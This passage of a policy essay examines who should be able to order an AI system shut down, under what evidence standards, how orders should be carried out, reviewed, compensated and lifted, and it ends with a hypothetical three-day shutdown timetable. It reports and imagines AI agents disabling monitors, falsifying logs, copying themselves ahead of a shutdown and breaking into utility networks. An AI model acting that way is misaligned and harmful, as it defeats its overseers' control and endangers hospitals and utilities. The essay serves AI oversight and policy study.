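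### The case for a government order, and its critics

Supporters of a public shutdown power argue that people should not have to rely on a company's word. T.J. Marlin, the security executive who warned about forged orders, compared such a law to Australian and German rules for critical infrastructure when he spoke to Computer Weekly. Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that nobody should deploy advanced models "without a reliable off switch". Both arguments support a duty to maintain shutdown controls, but they are less useful for deciding which official should be able to use them.

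In Britain, ControlAI and Alex Sobel argue for a kill switch on grounds of sovereignty. Sobel wrote that Britain "is not sovereign without an AI kill switch", and told *The Telegraph* that superintelligent AI beyond human control could do as much harm as a nuclear strike. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports that the government rejected calls for a kill switch in September. The article's title refers to the objection that more capable American systems would overwhelm Britain anyway. That is a fair point about systems running abroad, which Sobel's amendment could not reach, but it does not apply to an agent in a British data centre attacking a British hospital.

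Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier call it "dangerously unclear" who would use an AI kill switch, on what and when, despite public support for some action. They cite a September 2026 poll in which six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted a pause in development.

The AI Kill Switch Act partly answers this objection. It specifies who would give the order and most of what a company would have to stop, but its definition of an incident is a poor guide to when an order is justified. California's recommendations do not yet specify who could order a shutdown or when one would be justified.

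Other critics think a switch would make people less safe. In the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen argue that it would bring new risks to critical infrastructure, and that regulation should focus on testing, secure design and resilience. Those measures would make an emergency less likely and less harmful, but someone would still need to stop a system that passed its tests and then misbehaved, as systems in other industries sometimes do.

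In *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, an opinion piece for CyberScoop, O'Grady (2026) calls the controls required by the bill a backdoor and compares them to the Clipper chip. The US government promoted this encryption device in 1993, with a built-in way for officials to read messages. A researcher found a flaw in it the next year, and the plan collapsed. The comparison is only partly right, because Clipper required the government to hold keys, whereas under the bill the company keeps the controls and the government sends it an order. An intruder who took over the company's controls could still do great damage, but companies already have such controls for their own use.

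Ibrahim (2026), in *'AI Kill Switch Act' won't stop rogue AI*, objects to the breadth of the power and its harm to competition. The bill's $500 million revenue threshold spares small developers the direct cost of compliance, but it does not protect a small company whose only product depends on a large developer's model if that model is shut down. The ability to order less than a full shutdown therefore matters for competition too.

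### Political misuse

An official who can shut down a company's main product can also threaten to do so. During its dispute with Anthropic over military use of Claude, the Defense Department threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk. A commentator quoted in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* says this label is reserved for companies controlled by foreign adversaries. He took the threat as a message to every American company to accept the government's terms or lose its business.

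The dispute went to court. Tuli (2026), in *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext*, uses the case to argue that judges must distinguish genuine national security judgments from pretexts. The June export order to the same company shows why this is difficult. The order may have been unrelated to the earlier dispute, but the letter gave no specifics, so judges and the public have little to test. Kristoffersen (2026), in *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance*, warns that invoking "cybersecurity" can replace reasoning about hard policy choices.

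Governments' record with internet shutdowns gives this worry a firm basis. Lieu replies that without a new power, officials will improvise with an old one. That is persuasive, but his bill would leave the old power available. If Congress wants defined triggers to protect companies, it should also stop officials from using export law to avoid those triggers when the danger is a model's behaviour inside the United States.

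Officials can also abuse the power by not using it. A government might spare a company that finances its campaigns or supplies its army. The AI Kill Switch Act lets a company contest an order but gives nobody a way to contest a refusal to issue one. If a second body had the right to demand a decision, favouritism would be harder to hide.

### Free speech and due process

A chatbot's output is mostly text, so an American developer could argue that an order to shut it down restrains speech in advance. Courts are very suspicious of such restraints. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, despite the government's claim that publication would harm national security.

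Courts have not settled whether the same protection covers a model's output. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit against Character.AI over a teenager's death, declined to hold at that stage that chatbot output is speech. The purpose of an order also matters. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market, because the law was meant to address foreign access to users' data and did not target particular views.

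By that reasoning, the government should have little trouble defending an order against an agent that is breaking into computers, but much more trouble defending one against a chatbot that criticised the President. A model that gives instructions for making a weapon is a harder case, because the danger comes from the words themselves. An order that disabled only those answers would have a better chance in court than one that closed the whole service.

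Ordering a shutdown before the company gets a hearing raises a due-process objection, but American law allows it in real emergencies. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let federal inspectors halt a mine immediately if they found an imminent danger. The Court relied on the urgency, the law's specific standards and the prompt review afterwards, including a decision within five days on a request for temporary relief.

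The AI Kill Switch Act also sets a five-day limit, but a company's petition fails if the Secretary does not respond by then. The company's access to the federal appeals court would help to offset that weakness. An order based on an undefined "emergency", as in California's outline, would be more open to legal challenge because it would lack the specific standards that the mining law had.

### State and federal authority

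The case for state power rests mainly on the lack of federal action. Rubenstein (2026) argues in *The Myth of Inevitability* that unless Congress acts, states have a political opening and a moral duty to protect their citizens. The Governor of California makes the same case, accusing Washington of leaving regulation to the companies. California also has a practical advantage, because its inspectors could visit many of the people and offices that would carry out a shutdown order. According to the state, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based there.

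A shutdown order would go much further than the transparency and reporting laws that AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes in California, New York and Illinois. A report mostly affects the company, while a shutdown order from California could take a model away from hospitals in Ohio and Japan. People there can't vote in California, and its officials have little reason to consider their losses when deciding whether to order a shutdown.

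A state law can be valid even if it has effects outside the state. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the affected farms were elsewhere. But that law governed sales inside California, and an order to stop a model everywhere would be harder to defend. An order that covered only users in California would do little to stop an agent from attacking computers in other states.

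Congress could settle the conflict by overriding state law, as some drafts would, but removing the states' powers before a federal power exists would be unwise. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that President Trump had promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Democrats won both houses, as they did in November, but also that AI is one of the few subjects with support in both parties. A federal law is therefore possible but far from certain. A workable compromise would let a state order a brief stop in an imminent emergency, after which a federal authority would have to confirm the order or let it end.

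### Dividing the decision

Since every candidate has a serious weakness, it makes sense to divide the authority. The developer should have a legal duty to act first when certain events occur, such as an agent disabling a monitor or entering an outside system without permission. Under such a rule, the company would not have to weigh the public's losses against its own, which it would probably do badly, judging by the arithmetic. A government order would be the backstop for the four failures Colgan and colleagues describe. The law would need to specify how long an official should wait for the developer to act, or each might assume the other was handling the problem.

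How many public bodies should have to agree is less clear. Suppose two bodies each wrongly order a shutdown in 10% of false alarms and miss 10% of real dangers, and that their errors are independent. If both must approve a shutdown beforehand, wrongful shutdowns fall to 1% of false alarms, but missed dangers rise to 19%. If either can act alone, wrongful shutdowns rise to 19% and missed dangers fall to 1%. With the costs used earlier, requiring two approvals would be better than trusting one body only if false alarms outnumbered real dangers by more than 79 to one. Requiring a second approval would also delay the shutdown.

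A better arrangement would let one national official order a stop at once, with the order lapsing unless a second body approved it soon after. Mistaken orders would then usually end quickly. The second body might also wrongly let a dangerous system restart, but by then investigators would have had time to gather evidence, and the developer would still have its own duty to keep the system stopped.

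The second body should not answer to the official who gave the order. The AI Kill Switch Act requires the Secretary to consult two officials, but they would not meet this test because they and the Secretary serve the same President. A judge with access to technical advisers would be more independent. The judge should also see evidence from outside the developer's systems, such as a cloud provider's records, so that falsified logs could not mislead both the judge and the official who gave the order.

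## What procedure should a shutdown order follow?

If one official can stop an AI system and a judge must then confirm or end the order, the law must also specify what each does, in what sequence and on what evidence. No American, British or EU law in force sets out the whole procedure. The most complete version is a voluntary framework for developers from 2023, and some of its wording has reached Congress.

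### From a developers' framework to the 2026 bills

In July 2023 Anthropic's Dario Amodei, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Senator Richard Blumenthal discussed at a Senate hearing how to recall dangerous models from the market. Two months later, *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) set out what a developer would need in order to recall one. It described five kinds of measure that a developer could combine to suit the danger: blocking particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing a capability, banning certain uses, and shutting the model down. For example, filtering answers might stop a model from giving out pathogen designs, while a cap on output would slow a disinformation campaign.

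The framework, adapted from cybersecurity, has four stages: preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. It applies only when the developer controls access to the model, so it does not cover downloaded copies.

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) repeated the list, described the measures as a spectrum, and stressed that they depend on thresholds and continuous logging. California's SB 1047, from the same year, required only the ability to carry out a full shutdown. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), a Chinese national standards committee issued an emergency response guide for generative AI services in September 2025.

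The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, uses the vocabulary O'Brien and his co-authors used in 2023. It refers to a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", with measures ranging from slowing a model to shutting it down. O'Brien and his co-authors counted destroying a model as a form of shutdown, but the bill would require the company to preserve the weights, a difference that matters for investigators.

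Because the Secretary could give orders only after an incident had occurred, the company alone would decide whether to take any earlier steps.

California has moved back towards full shutdown. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, describes the governor's September order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. The Governor of California's November announcement mentions immediate shutdown but no lesser order, although the containment protocols it recommends could include lesser orders.

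### From an alert to a confirmed incident

The first warning may come from a monitoring tool, a customer's complaint, a journalist or a victim. Most warnings will be false, even with very good monitoring. Suppose customers start 100,000 agent runs a day, one of which is dangerous, and a monitor catches 99% of dangerous runs but wrongly flags one harmless run in a thousand. The monitor would raise about 100 false alarms for each real one.

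A second check with the same accuracy raises that chance to about 91% if its errors are independent of the first check's. Two tools that read the same falsified log do not meet this condition, so the second check should use records that the suspect system cannot alter, such as a cloud provider's traffic data or a report from the victim.

Staff also learn to ignore alerts when there are too many false alarms. O'Brien and colleagues suggest grading alerts and responses, with a low threshold for mild measures and a higher one for disruptive ones. Staff would also sort the alerts into real incidents, false alarms and approved activity such as security tests. The last category needs care, because OpenAI's responders traced the suspicious traffic in June 2026 to an approved test and let it continue.

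Security teams sometimes watch an intruder before acting, to learn who they are and what they want. Watching an AI agent in the same way could help find its other copies before a first shutdown alerts them. But teams can easily watch for too long, so someone should set a time limit and have the authority to end the wait.

### How certain the evidence must be

The 2026 proposals set different standards for ordering a shutdown, and some set almost none. H.R. 9917 requires the Secretary to determine that an incident has occurred but doesn't say how sure the Secretary must be. In Britain, Alex Sobel's amendment requires "reasonable grounds to believe". California's recommendations would let officials stop systems "they deem dangerous", in the words of Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026).

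The FRONTIER Act defines four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which can occur without harm. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that the government would see a lot but could act only on large events.

A single standard of proof is hard to set because an order depends on judging both what the system did and what it might do next. Records from two companies may show almost beyond doubt that an agent disabled a monitor and entered an electricity company's network. But officials can only forecast whether it would go on to cause a blackout, and an honest estimate might be 5%. If they had to show that a disaster was more likely than not, they could not act, even though a much smaller chance can justify a shutdown.

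A better procedure would require strong evidence of the conduct and a stated estimate of the danger. In June 2026 Anthropic and its critics agreed that researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards, but they disagreed about how much harm could follow, which the government's letter left out. A written estimate would have given the company a specific claim to answer.

Costlier and longer measures should also require stronger evidence. Staff can pause one internal run on suspicion, since restarting it costs little. Keeping a widely used product off the market for a month needs evidence that has survived a challenge from the company.

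Thresholds agreed in advance reduce the room for argument. In an example from O'Brien and colleagues, the trigger is demonstrable evidence that someone is using a model to design a new dangerous pathogen. The developer then calls an emergency meeting, restricts the model to safety-critical customers and moves everyone else to the previous generation of the model. Bureau of AI argues that a law can authorise a shutdown in a single sentence, but that making sure people know which evidence triggers it is harder.

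### Choosing the measure and giving the order

Feldgoise and colleagues point out that an official has to trace the incident, find the intervention owner, choose the least disruptive measure that will work, and decide how to check the result.

The most likely mistake is calling the wrong company. The FRONTIER Act would create a public register of large frontier developers, which would help officials identify a developer. It would also require developers to disclose their owners, at least to the Commerce Department. Neither rule would help an official find the cloud provider, the customer running a licensed copy, or a phone number that someone answers at night.

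Another mistake is to choose a narrow measure that fails. OpenAI's partial fix in early July 2026 held for about three days. An order for a narrow measure could therefore state what would count as failure and which broader measure would follow. The official would then not have to start the procedure again, and the company would know what to prepare.

The order should state its exact scope, the reasons for it, when it expires and how to appeal. To guard against forgery, the company's staff should confirm any order to shut down or restart by calling the issuer on a number they already have.

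Some shutdowns are too urgent for these steps. O'Brien and colleagues recommend automatic action when the damage would be irreversible within moments, such as when model weights start leaving the company. For slower dangers, they point to the Andon cord, which lets any worker on a Toyota production line stop the line. That approach suits a developer's own research, where a needless stop does little harm, but giving so many people the power to stop a model used by hospitals would be reckless.

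### Carrying out the order and keeping the evidence

If several companies control the shutdown, they should act together. Before they do, staff should save the logs and the contents of the machines' memory, because switching off a server can erase the best evidence of what an agent was doing. If the danger is too urgent to wait for this, the companies should shut the servers down first.

A stop may contain an incident without fixing its cause. If a user has already obtained a pathogen design and sent it to others, disabling the account will not retrieve the design, though wider restrictions can prevent another user from obtaining one the same way. Fixing the cause may take weeks of retraining and testing, and may create new faults.

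Someone other than the company should verify the shutdown, as H.R. 9917 would require. The company must also keep the weights, but store them so that a thief could not run them. It could encrypt the stored copy and split the key with a court-appointed custodian, so that neither could restart the model alone.

Users need to be told what has happened, but in stages. O'Brien and colleagues would contact safety-critical customers first, then other businesses, then individuals. Telephoning the first group also helps keep the notice from an agent that may be reading the news or the company's email.

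### Hospitals, utilities and others who depend on the system

Early public shutdowns were comparatively easy because few people had come to depend on the systems. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days in 2022. O'Brien and colleagues worried that companies would hesitate more to shut down a model once other firms had built products on it. That dependence is now common enough that TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) singles out business continuity as a concern about H.R. 9917.

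One way to protect essential services is an allowlist of customers who keep access when everyone else loses it. Other ways are to move them to an earlier model or to fall back on ordinary software or human staff. Allowlists and earlier models can both fail, as the hypothetical cases in *Deployment corrections* show. In one, a developer decides against an allowlist because attackers might break into the listed accounts and continue from there. In another, listed customers keep receiving corrupted answers to about 15% of their requests, and the developer refuses to restore any earlier model until it has checked whether those models behave the same way.

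An earlier model is therefore a good fallback when the danger comes from something new in the latest version, but not when the whole family may share the cause. In July 2026 OpenAI shut down every workload using its research model's family, not only those using the version that had done most of the hacking.

Customers can always fall back on their staff if the staff still know how to do the work. A hospital could work out how long it can run safely without the model, practise working without it for that long, and tell the developer. The official would then know that one hospital can manage for a day and another for only two hours. Customers also need to test the earlier model on their own tasks, since instructions written for one model may work badly on another. O'Brien and colleagues propose putting fallback plans into contracts, but add that for some tasks it is safer not to rely on AI.

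### Court review before or after the order

An emergency order has to take effect before a court reviews it, because an agent can copy itself within minutes and even a quick ruling can take a day. The case for skipping prior review is much weaker when the government wants to restrict a model because of what it might enable over the coming months. There is time for a hearing first, and officials should have to show why they cannot wait for one.

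H.R. 9917 leaves it to the company to go to court. It would be fairer to make the official apply for court approval within 24 hours, as California requires for emergency phone shutdowns. Otherwise, a small company might give in because it could not prepare a case in time, and a company that wanted to please the government might never bring one.

The judge also needs options between approving the order and cancelling it, because a full stay would put the whole system back into use while its safety was still in dispute. For example, the judge could restore the chat service but leave the model's ability to run commands switched off. If the evidence is secret, a lawyer with security clearance could challenge it on the company's behalf.

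### How long an order should last

California's experience with other emergencies is a good reason to make shutdown orders expire automatically. State law tells the governor to end a state of emergency at the earliest possible date, but the Legislative Analyst's Office found in *Improving Legislative Oversight of Emergency Authorities* (2025) that many had stayed open longer than necessary. Governors proclaimed 295 emergencies between November 2003 and December 2024, and the 242 that had ended by then had lasted about three and a half years on average. Most concerned fires and storms, where recovery can take years, so the average overstates how long emergencies stayed open unnecessarily. But the state had no formal process for reviewing whether an emergency should continue.

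The Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the state legislature, recommended that emergencies lapse unless the governor renews them. Before each renewal, the administration would have to explain how it had used its powers, why ordinary procedures were not enough, what conditions would end the emergency and when it expected to meet them. The governor would need the legislature's consent to continue an emergency past a final date, and a report would follow. The recommendations concern disasters, but they fit AI orders well because a company that knows the conditions for ending an order can start work on them.

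A shutdown order could last 72 hours on the official's authority, then 14 days at a time with a judge's approval, up to a limit of perhaps three months. After that, the government should rely on ordinary regulation. The exact figures matter less than the rule that the government must justify each extension with fresh evidence.

Stock exchanges already use very short automatic stops. On American exchanges, trading pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%, unless the fall comes late in the day. At 20% the market closes until the next day. The 7% trigger, which was public in advance, stopped trading four times in March 2020. Each time the market reopened on schedule, without anyone having to decide whether to restart it.

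In January 2016, China's stock exchanges introduced a system that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. The market hit both thresholds on the first trading day and again three days later, and regulators then suspended the system. The thresholds were so close together that traders probably rushed to sell before the market closed.

An AI shutdown trigger could have a similar effect if an agent anticipated it and copied itself first. AI also has no equivalent of a share index, so its triggers have to be events such as a disabled monitor. A pause gives traders time to think but doesn't repair a faulty model, so an order can safely lapse on a timer only if the developer has a separate duty to keep a dangerous system off.

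### Who pays for a mistaken shutdown

An order can be reasonable and still prove unnecessary. In the earlier example, a $50 million shutdown would prevent $4 billion of harm if the danger were real, and there is a 5% chance that it is. Twenty such orders would cost $1 billion and on average prevent $4 billion of harm, but 19 of the 20 would stop a model that would have caused no harm. If the agency had to pay the $950 million for those 19 from its own budget, it would soon stop giving such orders.

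If the government never compensates companies for shutdowns, officials have less reason to choose a narrow measure or to end it promptly. Under a fair rule, the government would compensate the company when a court finds that the official lacked reasonable grounds for the order or kept it in force after those grounds had disappeared. The money should come from a general public fund. A company that hid evidence or ignored its own alarms should not be compensated.

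American law has a partial precedent for compensation. When a California governor commandeers private property in an emergency, the state pays the owner its reasonable value, although the Legislative Analyst's Office notes that the law sets no deadline for payment. A shutdown is different because the state stops the company from using its property but does not use the property itself.

Customers also lose out in a shutdown, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest compensating them with service credits or refunds. The terms would be settled before release so that the cost does not make a developer hesitate to shut a system down. They also warn that a contract guaranteeing a minimum level of service could push a developer to restart too early, and recommend an exception for emergencies. These measures would not help a patient whose hospital had to postpone an operation, which is another reason to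 fund fallback systems in advance.

### Who may authorise a restart

Neither the developer nor the official who ordered the shutdown should decide alone when to restart the model, because the developer loses money every day it is off and the official will be blamed if the restart goes wrong. Sobel's amendment would require a post-mortem before a data centre "is allowed to resume operations" but does not specify who gives permission.

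Vaccine trials offer a tested way to divide this decision. If a participant becomes ill, the investigator tells the company, which informs the regulator and an independent safety board. Either the company or the board can pause the trial. The board then investigates and recommends whether to restart, and regulators accept the recommendation or ask for more information. AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson and Eli Lilly all paused Covid-19 trials in this way in 2020.

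AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in several countries to resume its trials. The British trial resumed within a week, but the American one did not until late October. The developer of a hosted model would face the same problem if several governments had stopped the model, and could restore service country by country only if it could tell where its users were.

To restart an AI system, the developer would apply, outside testers would examine the repair, and the court or regulator that had approved the order would decide. O'Brien and colleagues call for an "extremely high bar" when a model has shown that it can cause a catastrophe, and accept that some models should never return. In less serious cases a restart can happen in stages, as in June 2026, when the US government let a limited set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again before others.

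### Drills

Few AI emergency exercises have been publicly documented. CISA held two tabletop exercises in 2024, in which officials and company experts talked through a security incident involving an AI system. They led to a playbook, published in January 2025, on what information companies could voluntarily share with the agency and one another. The RAND exercise with rogue AI agents found that it was difficult to work out who or what was behind an attack. These results all concern information, the part of an emergency that tabletop discussions test best.

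Discussing a shutdown cannot show whether the switch works. OpenAI learned on 20 September 2026, during a real escape, that its automatic stop was faulty. No government appears to have published the results of a live exercise in which officials ordered a frontier model shut down and checked that it had stopped.

The regular exercises in Sobel's amendment could help fill this gap. A useful drill would begin without warning at night, include a forged order among the genuine ones, and actually switch some customers to their fallback. It should also test the restart.

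### One order over three days

Suppose a law lets a national duty officer stop an AI system for 72 hours, after which the order lapses unless a judge approves it. A developer sells a model that businesses use to run software agents. Thirty hospitals and water companies are on its list of essential customers.

| Time | What happens | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 02:00 | A monitor flags 40 agent runs that are contacting electricity companies' computers. | Night staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. |
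| 02:30 | They cannot, although the agents' own logs look normal. | They save the machines' memory and pause the 40 runs. |
| 03:15 | A cloud provider's traffic records confirm that agents entered two companies' networks. | The developer calls the duty officer and both victims. |
| 04:00 | More attacks begin from a licensed copy that a customer runs at a second cloud provider. The customer does not answer. | The developer switches off its own command-running tool for everyone, but it cannot reach the copy. |
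| 05:00 | The duty officer identifies the second provider as the intervention owner. | The officer orders it to suspend the account and lock the weights, and orders the developer to keep the tool off. A further attack will trigger a full stop. |
| 05:10 | Both companies call back on a number they hold on file. | They confirm that the order is genuine and carry it out within 15 minutes. |
| 07:00 | A third electricity company reports a break-in. The agents came from customers who use their own command-running software. | The narrow measure has failed. Staff telephone the essential customers to warn them of a full stop. |
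| 08:00 | The developer stops all inference of the model. | Hospitals and water companies switch to manual work, because nobody has yet tested the earlier model for the same behaviour. |
| 14:00 | Tests of the earlier model find no sign of it. | Essential customers move to that model, without command-running tools. |
| Wednesday, 05:00 | The officer's 24 hours to apply to the court run out. | The officer has filed the evidence, including the cloud provider's records. |
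| Wednesday, 15:00 | Inspectors find one more copy running in a test environment. | The developer stops it and searches for others. |
| Thursday, 10:00 | At the hearing, the developer argues that its own chat app played no part in the attacks. | The judge's technical adviser checks the records and agrees. |
| Thursday, 16:00 | The judge approves the order for 14 days but exempts the chat app. | The judge lists the tests that the model must pass before agents can use it again. |
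| Friday, 02:00 | The chat app returns for a small share of users, with extra monitoring. | Access for agents stays off. |

The hour between the third break-in and the full stop is the most debatable part of this timetable. It gives hospitals time to prepare, but the agents could enter another network in that time. If earlier drills had shown that every hospital could switch to manual work in 15 minutes, the officer could have ordered the stop for 07:15.

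The order at 05:00 also works only if the second cloud provider is within the country's jurisdiction. If its servers and owners were abroad, the officer could only ask the provider to cooperate, and the electricity companies would have to defend themselves while they waited for an answer.
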